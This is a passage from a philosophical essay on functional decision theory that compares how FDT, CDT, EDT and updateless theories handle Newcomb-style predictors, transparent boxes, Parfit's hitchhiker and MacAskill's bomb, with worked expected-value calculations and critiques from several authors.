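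Schwarz also asks whether FDT would still return the same things for other problems if it had returned something else for this one. We understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, but a claim about what FDT returns isn't limited to any time or place. If its outputs for other problems would change too, an agent might have to choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. MacAskill has a related worry about Yudkowsky and Soares's sum. When he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines one whose laws of nature are so different that it contains no atoms and nothing of value.

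Yudkowsky and Soares avoid these results by taking the dependence graph as given. Arithmetic, atoms and FDT's outputs in other problems stay the same unless an arrow leads to them from the output the agent changes.

Functional decision theory needs a graph of subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out its structure from observation and experiment as "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". They don't know whether Pearl's methods are suited to it. They point out that an agent needs only a small class of counterpossibles, mostly about how someone's prediction would vary with her own output. People handle these fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

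In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the problem is philosophical as well as technical, and probably isn't well posed. jessicata considers mathematical theories strong enough to prove what any program returns, if it returns anything. Such a theory becomes inconsistent if we add the assumption that a program returns something else. We could restore consistency by giving up some other claim, but logic alone doesn't determine which one. jessicata concludes that the conditionals FDT needs do not exist, and that nobody can adequately formalize FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares stated it. We could still replace the impossible supposition with a different one.

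### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Some possible agents do choose A, so being one of them is not contradictory.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea and reject it. In their version, the agent asks what would happen if she used some other decision function, and then imitates whichever function does best. They object that the predictor modelled the function she actually uses. To keep the prediction consistent with her act, she would have to imagine the predictor finding that this function behaves like another one, which is again impossible. The objection works if she imagines switching functions after the prediction, but not if she imagines having been a different kind of agent all along. The predictor would then have modelled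 a different function and got a different answer, which involves nothing impossible.

However, the agent may have to set aside some of what she knows. An AI like Dai's, which can read its own source code, could work out what kind of agent it is. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares always hold fixed the agent's knowledge that she follows FDT, but don't explain why.

The ordinary supposition and the impossible one lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem but to different choices in a case Schwarz calls Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced exactly the same choice. If he supposes that FDT recommends having no children, he has to suppose that his father may well have had none, so under FDT he should have children.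 If he supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who remains childless, his father's choice is unaffected and he should not have children.

Schwarz's supposition looks more sensible here, but it rules out some cooperation that Yudkowsky and Soares want to allow. Two agents on different sides of the universe might arrive at the same decision function independently. If one had been a different kind of agent, the other would still have been the same, so Schwarz's supposition gives neither agent a reason to cooperate.

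A momentary agent can carry out the calculation in Schwarz's version, because it uses only her present beliefs about herself and the predictor. It is harder to explain why the result should guide her, and resolute choice ran into the same difficulty. The predictor examined a person who existed earlier, and on Hedden's view the momentary agent should treat that person's attitudes as she would a stranger's. If "the kind of agent I am" refers to a character she inherited from this earlier person, she is asking what it would have been good for someone else to be like.

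The supposition can help her only if the kind is a type that includes her, the earlier person and the predictor's model, regardless of their histories. "Things that compute this decision function" would be such a type. She could then suppose that they all belong to another type, whose members choose differently, without supposing anything impossible. But she would still need to know what makes something a member of the type, which was MacAskill's question.

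### Defining dependence through correlation

Some defenders of FDT say that dependence is correlation that survives a change of source code. The test is whether the prediction still matches the act as we vary the program the agent might have had. Each of these programs returns what it really would return, so the test doesn't involve counterpossibles. A prediction made by simulating the agent or proving something about its code changes along with the program. A prediction based on the agent's nationality doesn't, because a Scot with different source code is still a Scot. Two calculators that both happen to be pink also fail the test.

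The test gives different results depending on what we hold fixed. If we change the agent's program and leave her twin's alone, even an exact copy stops matching her. If we change both programs together, they match because we decided they should. Changing both makes sense if somebody copied the twin from her, since a change before the copying would show up in both. We have no similar reason to change both if two agents developed the same function separately, so we can't apply the definition to them until we choose a range of possibilities to compare.

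Correlation also has no direction. Vivek Hebbar (2026) illustrates why this matters in *Operationalizing FDT*, with an example in which you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money would then guarantee that you won't die soon, but it wouldn't be the reason you survive. An agent who relied on the correlation would burn the money for the same kind of reason that evidential decision theorists give up smoking in the lesion case. Hebbar doubts that anyone could end up in this position and is unsure whether burning the money is wrong.

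Hebbar proposes recovering the direction of dependence with a method that statisticians use for ordinary causes. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them tells you nothing more about the other. Suppose two predictors separately model the same agent. Each one's forecast is evidence about the other's, but if you already know what the agent's function returns, it may tell you nothing more, as we would expect if both forecasts depend on the function. Hebbar's agent starts with an intuitive graph of how logical facts depend on one another, checks whether her probabilities show the independences that the graph implies, and revises the graph until they do.

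The method requires her to be uncertain. Once she is sure of two facts, neither can be evidence for the other, and the pattern disappears. Hebbar suggests rewinding her beliefs to a time before she knew the facts, or else comparing proofs. Let ℓ(A) be the length of the shortest proof of A. Then A and B are dependent if

ℓ(A and B) < ℓ(A) + ℓ(B)

Roughly, this happens when the two proofs share steps, so that proving A helps prove B. The agent can apply this test even to facts she already knows. Since people are usually confident about logical facts without having proofs of them, Hebbar would like to extend the test to less rigorous arguments.

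Hebbar's proposal is the most detailed of these, but it doesn't yet give the agent a graph she can rely on. Different graphs can imply the same independences. With only two facts, for instance, an arrow in either direction fits equally well. Hebbar expects real graphs to contain enough facts for some further relation to settle the direction, and also concedes that a proper theory would have to do without the initial intuitive guess. Comparing proofs has another weakness, since the proofs of two facts might share steps only because both use the same theorem of arithmetic.

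### If dependence is a matter of degree or convention

Most real predictors have imperfect models, so dependence will usually be a matter of degree. The argument can allow for this if step 4 is treated as a claim about probability. The agent's decision then settles an output that the prediction probably follows, and with the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, even a very small probability is enough to favor one-boxing. But the link between her choice and the prediction no longer rests on logic alone. Two people who both accept FDT may disagree about whether a driver's hunches respond to a hitchhiker's reasoning or only to her accent, and they would need evidence about drivers to settle it.

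The problem would be worse if dependence were a matter of convention. Suppose two descriptions of the predictor were equally good, but only one included an arrow from the agent's function to the prediction. The agent could then give herself a reason to leave $1,000 behind just by choosing the description with the arrow.

On Hedden's view of rationality, the agent could reply that she should use whichever graph she now believes in, which keeps the defence within a single moment. But another agent, with an equally good graph that lacked the arrow, would be just as rational in taking both boxes. Step 4 would then describe how an agent models her situation but no longer give her a reason to model it that way.

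## Calculating the choice after the prediction's result has been seen

In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses before she learns what the predictor did, so she has nothing to condition on. In transparent Newcomb, she can see the million in box B before she chooses. She might accept that her decision function determined the prediction and still think that, since the money is there, she may as well take box A too. The six steps don't specify how she should use the observation.

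### Where each theory puts the observation

The formulas for CDT and FDT differ in which variable the agent sets and in where her observation x appears. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, she sets the variable FDT(P, G, x), where P is her probabilities and G is her graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is also the name of the act she ends up choosing. The definition isn't circular, because while she is deciding, the variable stands for this act in her model and she doesn't yet need to know its value.

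If a causal decision theorist observes y instead of x, she conditions on OBS = y instead of OBS = x. A functional decision theorist treats the observation as an input to her function rather than conditioning on it, so if she observes y she sets a different variable, FDT(P, G, y).

Her graph for transparent Newcomb therefore has two outputs, one for seeing box B full and one for seeing it empty. The prediction depends only on the output for a full box. The prediction determines what is in B, and so which output her body will carry out.

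It matters that the predictor forecasts only the response to a full box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) considers a predictor who tries to forecast simply whether the agent will take one box. An agent could then resolve to take one box if and only if the million is missing. Every prediction about her would be false, which contradicts the problem's assumption that the predictor is accurate. Forecasting how she would respond to one particular observation avoids this contradiction.

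### The calculation at 99 per cent accuracy

Suppose the agent sees that both boxes are full. She sets the output for a full box to each possible value in turn and works out what follows. She also needs a probability q that she would take both boxes if she saw B empty, because B will be empty if the predictor expects her to take both.

If the output is "one box", the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the agent then sees a full box and leaves A behind. In the other 1 per cent of cases she sees an empty box and gets 1,000 with probability q. If the output is "two boxes", a correct prediction leaves B empty, and she gets the full 1,001,000 only when the predictor is wrong:

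One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q

Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q

The paper misprints the total for two boxes as $110,00 + q·$990. Leaving A is better by $979,990 − $980q, which is at least $979,010 whatever q is. q should be 1, because if the agent saw an empty box, she would be setting the output for an empty box, an output the predictor never considered, so taking A would gain her $1,000 and cost her nothing.

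When q is 1, the totals are 990,010 and 11,000. MacDermott and colleagues get the same two figures by calculating what an agent can expect in advance if she has bound herself to leave A on seeing B full, and what she can expect if she hasn't and will take both. Subtracting 1,001,000 from each gives −10,990 and −990,000, which are the hitchhiker's prospects in the desert as a payer and as a non-payer. A functional decision theorist already in the city does the same calculation she would have done in the desert and gets the same figures, which is why step 6 holds in these cases.

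The calculation oddly requires an agent who sees a full box to imagine that, if she took both boxes, she would probably be looking at an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, saying that an agent should entertain the hypothesis that if her action were different, she might have made different observations.

### Conditioning on the full box

Now suppose the agent still sets the output of her function but also conditions on what she sees. When she considers the output "two boxes", her model gives a 1 per cent chance that B is full and a 99 per cent chance that it is empty. Conditioning removes the 99 per cent and scales the 1 per cent up to certainty. The same happens to the 1 per cent chance of an empty box when she considers "one box". Her options are then worth:

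One box: 1,000,000

Two boxes: 1,001,000

She takes both boxes, as a causal or evidential decision theorist would, because she kept the contents of the box fixed while she varied her function's output. Her graph still has an arrow from her function to the prediction, as before, and she may believe everything that Yudkowsky and Soares say about subjunctive dependence.

Steps 1 to 4 are therefore not enough to make her leave A. In step 5 she counts everything that varies with her output, but this doesn't settle whether a full box counts as varying when she can see that it is full. The formula Yudkowsky and Soares give for this case includes the term OBS = full, but their general definition has no such term and their calculation doesn't use it. If she conditioned on it, she would take both boxes.

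### Three rules for observations

An agent could treat her observations in any of three ways. She could condition on all of them, as causal and evidential decision theorists do. She could ignore only those downstream of her choice, meaning those that would differ, according to her model, if the output she is choosing were different. Or she could condition on none of them, as in the FDT formula and Dai's updateless theory, and use each observation only as an input to her function.

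An agent who never conditions on what she observes usually makes the same choice as one who does. Suppose an agent sees rain and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Her output for rain takes effect only in the possible situations where it rains. The dry situations add the same amount to the value of each option, so they cancel when she compares the two, and she takes the umbrella just as she would if she had conditioned on the rain. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore deny that their agent ignores information, because she responds to what she sees by changing which output she sets.

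The cancelling fails when an output for one observation also affects what happens in situations where the agent observes something else. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a blackmailer who can release a secret that would cost the agent 1,000,000. She sends a threatening letter only if she predicts that the agent would pay 1,000 to stop her. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of agents that would refuse. An agent that would pay always receives the letter and loses 1,000. An agent that would refuse receives it 0.09 per cent of the time, and so loses 900 on average. An agent that never conditions on its observations therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter, when refusing will cost it the full 1,000,000. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1 per cent. An agent that conditions on the letter pays in either case.

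In transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent makes the same choice whether she forgets only the observations that depend on her or never conditions on any observation, because the only observation that matters is one the predictor or driver brought about. The two rules can lead to different choices when she has observed something that doesn't depend on her, such as how a coin landed.

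### Forgetting what is downstream

*Operationalizing FDT* explains why causal decision theorists don't face this choice between rules. When an agent evaluates an act by supposing that she performs it, she could either keep or forget what she has observed about the act's effects. With physical causation, both rules give the same result, because an act's effects lie in its future and she can't have observed any of them. But in a graph of logical dependence, the hitchhiker's being in town is downstream of whether her algorithm pays, and she has already observed that she is in town.

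Hebbar combines this choice with another. When the agent supposes a different output, she can also cut the arrows that lead into it, so that the supposition doesn't change her beliefs about whatever lies upstream. Cutting them is the causal approach and leaving them is the evidential one. In Hebbar's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. The four combinations give these results for a hitchhiker who is already in town:

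| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | 999 if she pays, 1,000 if she doesn't: keeps the money | 999 if she pays, 0 if she doesn't: pays |
| Leave incoming arrows (with observations kept, this is EDT) | 999 if she pays, 1,000 if she doesn't: keeps the money | 999 if she pays, 0 if she doesn't: pays |

Only forgetting the downstream facts makes a difference here. Cutting the incoming arrows matters in Hebbar's example about dying soon or burning $10. There, an agent who forgets the downstream facts but leaves the arrows burns the money, while one who cuts them doesn't.

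The left-hand column makes commitment part of the argument again. According to Hebbar, an agent who keeps her downstream observations will pay the driver only if she has some form of updatelessness that works like a commitment. If she forgets them, the supposition about her algorithm is enough for her to pay after she has reached the town. The claim that commitment is unnecessary therefore rests on forgetting as well as dependence.

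If the driver never makes mistakes, dependence itself seems to give the hitchhiker a reason to set aside the fact that she is in town. If she supposes that her algorithm doesn't pay but still assumes she is in town, she is supposing something that couldn't happen. We also set aside effects when we reason about ordinary causes. If you let go of a glass and see it break, and then ask what would have happened if you had held on to it, you don't imagine the pieces still on the floor. Likewise, an agent who thinks the full box depends on her output should stop assuming that it is full when she supposes a different output.

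The analogy supports forgetting as a way of working out what would have happened. But the person with the broken glass isn't deciding whether to hold on to it, and people who are deciding what to do normally take for granted what they can see. These two habits never conflict with ordinary acts, because the effects of an ordinary act come after it. So we can't use ordinary practice to decide which habit to follow when they do conflict.

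Hebbar's reason for forgetting downstream facts is that we have to if we want the hitchhiker to pay. Elsewhere in the post, Hebbar says that a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason. One reader objects that, in that case, it would be better to ask what it means for a decision to have good consequences than to test theories on cases where we already have an opinion. The objection was to Hebbar's list of test cases, but it applies equally to forgetting, because a causal decision theorist who doesn't already think the hitchhiker should pay has no reason to choose the right-hand column.

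Forgetting a fact is also harder than it sounds, because the agent may have inferred other things from it. A full box is evidence about whether the predictor made a mistake this time, which is not downstream of the agent's output. Suppose she forgets the box but keeps this inference. If she had thought herself equally likely to take one box or both, seeing B full leaves a 99 per cent probability that the prediction was right, and she still takes one. But if she had been 99.9 per cent sure that she would take both, a full box probably means that the predictor was wrong, and the probability that she was right falls to about 9 per cent:

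(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

Leaving A is better only if this probability is above about 0.5, so this agent would take both boxes. An agent who forgets both what she saw in the box and what she inferred from it leaves A in either case, so to leave A she has to forget more than the downstream fact. Hebbar recognizes that it is similarly difficult to forget a logical fact's value without also forgetting how the fact depends on others.

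Hebbar's final proposal goes further and has the agent never condition on observations, for a reason that doesn't involve predictors. Suppose a woman sleeps while someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes once. If it lands tails, she wakes twice and doesn't remember the first time. On one common view, she should consider tails twice as likely as heads whenever she wakes, because there are twice as many wakings after tails. But if she also believes that her choice settles what she does at both wakings, she counts the second waking twice. She will then accept a bet that wins $1 at each waking after tails and loses $3 after heads, although it loses her an average of 50 cents per toss.

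Never conditioning on observations prevents this, but Hebbar dislikes that the theory then has to treat a sum the agent does in her head differently from the same sum on a calculator's display. The agent still has to learn from logical arguments, such as the sum in her head, but reading the display counts as an observation.

### Updatelessness without subjunctive dependence

MacDermott and colleagues separate the two features of FDT with graphs that give each decision an extra variable for the rule, or policy, behind it. An accurate prediction depends on this rule. An updateful theory selects the act and conditions on the agent's observations, while an updateless theory selects the rule without conditioning on them.

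They combine this distinction with three ways of connecting a choice to its results. An evidential theory conditions on the choice, a causal theory intervenes on it in a graph of physical causes, and a functional theory intervenes on it in a graph that also contains logical dependence. The six resulting theories recommend the following:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
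|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent observes nothing about her twin's choice, so being updateless makes no difference. A theory based on interventions needs logical dependence to recommend cooperation there, since a physical change to her own rule would not change her twin's. Evidential theories recommend cooperation because of correlation. In transparent Newcomb, every updateful theory recommends taking two boxes, and every updateless theory recommends taking one. An updateless causal decision theorist leaves box A behind because her rule physically influenced the prediction, so she doesn't need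 subjunctive dependence.

Updatelessness combines selecting a rule with not conditioning on what has been seen, and neither is enough by itself. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who selects a rule but still conditions on the full box will choose a rule that takes both boxes. Refusing to condition doesn't help a causal decision theorist who selects only her act, because the act doesn't influence the prediction.

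They treat FDT as selecting a whole rule, whereas in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula the agent selects only the output for her present observation. This makes no difference in transparent Newcomb, where taking one box is better for every value of q. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects policies, and say that the distinction matters only in certain problems with several agents.

This result poses a problem for justifying updateless choice by subjunctive dependence. A functional decision theorist who conditions on the full box takes both boxes, while an updateless causal decision theorist takes one, so one-boxing here seems to come entirely from updatelessness. Even the kind of logical dependence used to explain the twins' choice may be unnecessary. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT can probably replace FDT adequately, because the two seem to disagree only on problems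 like the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect are badly defined.

### When a policy exists

The best answer for a defender of FDT starts from the original Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists take both boxes there and updateless causal decision theorists take one, although neither has observed anything about box B. The difference must come from choosing a policy instead of an act. In a graph of physical causes, the policy is a state of the agent that helped cause the prediction, so it existed before the prediction. The agent in front of the boxes chooses after the prediction, and nothing she does now affects that earlier state.

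She can therefore use updateless CDT to work out which policy would have had the best effects, but the theory can't explain how she could still adopt it in time. If she leaves A because it would have been good to have a one-boxing policy before the prediction, she is relying on the kind of reason that made resolute choice hard to understand. The output of a function, however, has no date, and if step 1 is right, she is determining it now. On this view, only subjunctive dependence lets a momentary agent choose the policy.

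*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes programmers who can change an agent's code after someone has copied it but before it plays a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. CDT rightly tells them to make the agent defect. But if they are writing the code that both the agent and its copy will run, they should make it cooperate. They are choosing a policy in both cases, and the right choice depends on whether the copy already exists.

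They treat policy selection and logical counterfactuals as separate ideas, and motivate logical counterfactuals with a case where a researcher already has an AI's source code and can release a virus. According to Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, they argue that a causal decision theorist who selects policies would not rewrite herself to refuse payment, for the same reason that one who selects acts would not.

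Barnett rejects this argument and defends a causal theory in which the agent chooses policies. Its formula is the causal one with a different variable:

E(V | do(POLICY = "in this problem, do a"))

In the virus case, Barnett identifies the policy with the AI's original source code. This code caused both the researcher's copy and the AI's present behaviour, so a causal decision theorist who evaluates policies will refuse to pay. Barnett finds it incoherent to say that the AI's eventual decision shows up in its original code but that the AI has no influence over that code when it chooses its policy.

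More generally, Barnett locates the policy in the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. This requirement keeps the policy from being located too early. In a deterministic universe, someone could in principle work out the agent's policy from the initial state, but that state doesn't implement her decision procedure. The agent also doesn't control the programmer who wrote her code.

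This makes cooperation between twins depend on their history. Suppose a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both agents, so under Barnett's theory they should cooperate. Suppose instead that the professor only tells the students to design an agent with their favourite decision theory, and they independently produce the same algorithm. Each agent then has a separate policy, and neither has a causal reason to cooperate. A functional decision theorist would cooperate in both cases, because the algorithm is the same.

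Barnett's theory also needs a rule that the agent does not condition on anything she observes after her policy comes into existence and before she acts. The hitchhiker arrives in the city during this period, so she ignores her arrival and pays the driver. Barnett admits that ignoring such evidence seems irrational at first, but defends it by arguing that giving an assurance and then keeping it makes the agent's life go as well as possible. This is a good reason to be someone who keeps assurances, but why the hitchhiker should act on that reason once she is in the city is no clearer than it was with resolute choice.

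The more basic difficulty is how the agent, standing in front of the boxes, can choose a physical state that existed before the prediction. Barnett says that choosing to take one box also means "choosing to have been" the kind of agent that does so. This can't be a causal claim, since her present choice doesn't cause her earlier state. Barnett argues for it on the grounds that a policy is just a collection of pairs, each matching a decision problem with an act, so anyone who chooses an act has chosen one of the pairs. But a collection of pairs is abstract, while the policy in Barnett's graph is an arrangement of transistors or neurons that existed at a particular time. To get from choosing a pair to choosing that arrangement, the agent has to assume subjunctive dependence, meaning that the arrangement computed the same function as her present deliberation and that by settling the function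 now she settles what the arrangement did.

The defender's answer therefore succeeds against updateless CDT as a theory for a momentary agent. An agent who evaluates her options by their physical effects can endorse the updateless policy, but unless she committed to it earlier, she needs something like subjunctive dependence to treat it as a policy she is still choosing. This argument doesn't apply to updateless EDT, which makes no claim about what she brings about. A proponent of updateless EDT would have to explain why the agent should act on the evidence her policy would have given her about a box whose contents she can now see.

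The answer doesn't justify updatelessness. A functional decision theorist who conditions on seeing the full box also thinks she is now settling the output that the predictor modelled. She still takes both boxes, because she won't count a benefit she already has. Subjunctive dependence connects her present choice to the million, but the rule about observations determines whether that connection can affect her choice after she has seen the money.

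Forgetting what is downstream is easier to defend from the standpoint of one moment than never conditioning, the other rule that leads her to leave A. The calculation that gave 990,010 and 11,000 uses only the payoffs, her graph and her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, all of which she has now, so she doesn't have to defer to anything she believed before she looked. Never conditioning requires a complete set of probabilities that leaves out all her evidence. She could hold such probabilities now, alongside her actual beliefs, but she would need a reason to let them guide her. Barnett makes this complaint about a theory by Christopher Meacham, in which agents evaluate policies by the probabilities they ought to have if they had no evidence.

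Forgetting what is downstream needs only one assumption besides dependence. When an agent supposes a different output in order to decide, she should set aside whatever would have been different, even if she can see it. A critic can accept steps 1 to 4 and still reject this assumption, arguing that the agent is deciding what to do about a box she knows is full.

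## The objection that the agent already knows what is in the box

DiGiovanni argues that an agent who can see the million in box B has no reason to leave the $1,000 in box A, because she is certain the million will still be there if she takes both boxes. Building on Hedden's view, he treats the agent before and after she looks as two decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence. He thinks neither has to accept the other's point of view.

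The earlier agent wants the later one to be someone the predictor expects to leave A. The later agent can't make B more likely to be full, so from her perspective taking both is worth $1,000 more. If they end up poorer than they might have been, that results from both agents' decisions, and neither could entirely control it. The later agent has no duty to put it right, because she is choosing one action and not a sequence. Schwarz similarly concludes in *Aggregating utility across time* that every decision problem is really a one-shot problem if an agent judges by her present preferences and counts her later choices among the states of the world.

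A defender of UDT can reply that the agent is choosing a policy, and that the policy of leaving A when she sees that B is full earns the most. DiGiovanni answers that it earns the most only according to the prior, under which B might have been empty. The agent no longer holds that prior. A defender who uses it to rank policies assumes that she should set aside what she has seen, which is what the defender was supposed to show.

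This answer works against anyone who takes the prior as a premise. An agent who forgets only what is downstream of her choice doesn't defer to the prior in the same way, but she still needs to give DiGiovanni a reason for forgetting. He also makes an assumption, that the best choice from the agent's own perspective is the best one given everything she knows. He says he sees no independent justification for judging success from anyone else's perspective.

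Carlsmith asked why someone who would rig up a bomb to make himself pay the driver shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to a case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you safe in the city with the driver. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She is as glad as you are that you are safe, but she doesn't burn the money because doing so now would contribute nothing to the rescue.

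The comparison shows that being glad of the rescue is not a reason to pay, but it doesn't count against subjunctive dependence, because the driver never predicted anything about your mother. If the driver had rescued you only after predicting that she would burn the money, a functional decision theorist would say that she should burn it. DiGiovanni would presumably still say that she should keep it, and the example doesn't show which of them is right.

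### Binding a later self and merely intending

DiGiovanni accepts that if the earlier agent can psychologically bind her later self to leave A, she should, because doing so has good effects by her own standards at the time. In that case, she does not need UDT. But merely intending that her later self leave A does not bind the later self or oblige her to follow through, just as declaring your support for a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it.

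One might object that people often carry out their intentions, and that there is always some gap between intending and acting. DiGiovanni replies that usually either nothing relevant changes during the gap, or the intention already determines what the person will do, so she has nothing left to decide. Present feelings also help people keep ordinary resolutions. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. DiGiovanni struggles to imagine motivating himself to leave A and then, with the open boxes in front of him, feeling worse about taking both.

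DiGiovanni relies on the same distinction in a discussion of bets in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, where a participant raises an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga. Sally, who cares only about money, turned down one bet while planning to accept a second. When the second bet arrives, her beliefs and the monetary results of accepting it are the same as if she had never made the plan. Elga concludes that rationality can't require different choices in the two cases, and that unless Sally minds breaking plans, a rule against it is as groundless as a rule against breaking mirrors. DiGiovanni replies that he is proposing binding commitments, not plans, so once Sally has bound herself she has no second choice to make.

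*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping FDT's recommendations but dropping the claim that following them is rational at the time of choice. (LessWrong is the online forum where Dai published his proposal.) Instead, the agent makes one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A hitchhiker who has done this pays the driver out of loyalty to her past self, even though she considers paying irrational. The post's author thinks this framing ultimately fails, but offers it to people who find FDT absurd.

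People may well be able to commit themselves in this way, but the commitment wouldn't give the hitchhiker a justification at the moment of paying. If it prevents her from keeping the money, she has nothing to decide. If she could keep the money but pays because she would hate herself for betraying her past self, she is acting on a present preference that doesn't involve subjunctive dependence.

### Time-slice FDT

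One reader of DiGiovanni's post asks whether his objection still allows a "time-slice FDT". Such an agent uses subjunctive dependence to calculate the effects of her choice, so she takes one box in ordinary Newcomb's problem. In the transparent version she takes both, because her certainty about what is in the box overrides the dependence. She is the agent from the previous section who sets the output of her function but also conditions on the full box.

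DiGiovanni doubts even the first half of this position. He doesn't see why an agent should regard herself as an algorithm rather than just a particular physical thing, since algorithms seem to be abstractions we use to represent physical processes. He shares the intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy, but points out that EDT can explain this without treating the agent as an algorithm. Dai replies that thinking in terms of algorithms seemed to him the only way to make decision theory well defined. An AI that knows its source code could work out the logical consequences of its output, whereas even a superintelligent AI could not know its own exact physical details. He admits he doesn't know how to apply this to humans, who don't know their source code.

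Dai's reply supports choosing among outputs, but it leaves open how an agent should treat an observation. An agent could accept the reply and still take both boxes in transparent Newcomb. Time-slice FDT is therefore a serious rival to updateless policy choice for anyone who wants to combine subjunctive dependence with Hedden's view of rationality.

Its recommendation depends heavily on how sure the agent is of what she sees. Suppose the glass is cloudy, so that with probability d an empty box looks full or a full one looks empty. The predictor, right 99 per cent of the time, has forecast how the agent will respond to a box that looks full. If the agent supposes that her output is "two boxes" and conditions on B's looking full, the probability that B is really empty is

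0.99d / (0.99d + 0.01(1 − d))

When d is one in a million, this probability is about 0.0001. The risk costs her about $99, which is less than the $1,000 in A, so she takes both boxes. When d is one in a thousand, the probability is about 0.09 and the risk costs her about $90,000, so she leaves A behind. Her choice changes when d is roughly one in 100,000. An evidential decision theorist would make the same choices for the same reasons. DiGiovanni's objection thus has its full force only when the agent is very nearly certain.

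### MacAskill's bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case where the agent has much more to lose. She must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a bomb that will certainly burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she explains that she predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

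The description doesn't specify what the predictor was forecasting. In a comment under the post, Dai points out that if the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing no bomb, UDT recommends Right, as common sense does. UDT gives the recommendation MacAskill has in mind only if the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rewrites the case to specify this second forecast, and replaces the $100 with a few hours of cleaning up glitter.

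Let L be the dollar loss that would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. If her output on seeing the bomb is "Left", the predictor almost certainly put no bomb in the box, and her expected loss is L divided by a trillion trillion. If her output is "Right", she almost certainly loses $100. So FDT recommends Left unless L is more than about 100 trillion trillion dollars. An agent who conditions on seeing the bomb instead expects to lose L if she takes Left and $100 if she takes Right.

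MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and that taking Left is worse than the least plausible recommendations of CDT or EDT.

Abram Demski replies that taking Left is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill describes the situation after the agent has seen the bomb, but his description also implies that other outcomes were possible. Demski thinks we should state a decision problem only if we can say how agents would predictably come to face it, and that we should then judge the agents by how well they do over that whole process. Some defenders of FDT compare the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent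 odds and loses, which doesn't show that it was irrational to bet.

The gambler can't withdraw her stake when she sees the losing card, but the agent facing the bomb can still take the right-hand box. A closer comparison would be a gambler who sees that she has lost and could take back her stake, but leaves it on the table because the odds were good. Demski's standard explains why someone would want to be an agent who takes Left. For the agent who has read the note, it only restates the instruction to judge by the prior, which was DiGiovanni's complaint.

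MacAskill considers the reply that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything. He answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that his principle could be replaced with one about near-certainty. The replacement wouldn't work, because the predictor is far more reliable than anyone's eyesight. Suppose that, if there were no bomb, the agent would still have a one in a million chance of misreading the note and mistaking something harmless for a bomb. Given that she takes Left, that error is a million trillion times more likely than a mistake by the predictor. An evidential decision theorist would therefore take Left as well, unless L were above about 100 million trillion dollars. A principle about near-certainty would count against EDT too, so the case singles out FDT only if the agent is completely certain.

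A thought experiment can legitimately assume such certainty, but nobody has experienced it, which makes intuitions about the bomb less trustworthy. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about the cases that are supposed to favour FDT. He finds the answers to these cases much less obvious than Yudkowsky and Soares do, because the problems are so unlike anything people normally face.

### Mechanical blackmail

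The probabilities are more familiar in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, where the agent can pay $1,000 to prevent a leak that would cost her $1,000,000. The leak would cost the blackmailer just as much, so she threatens only people she expects to pay. The blackmailer has also left the threat to a computer program that she can't stop once it is running, even if the agent refuses.

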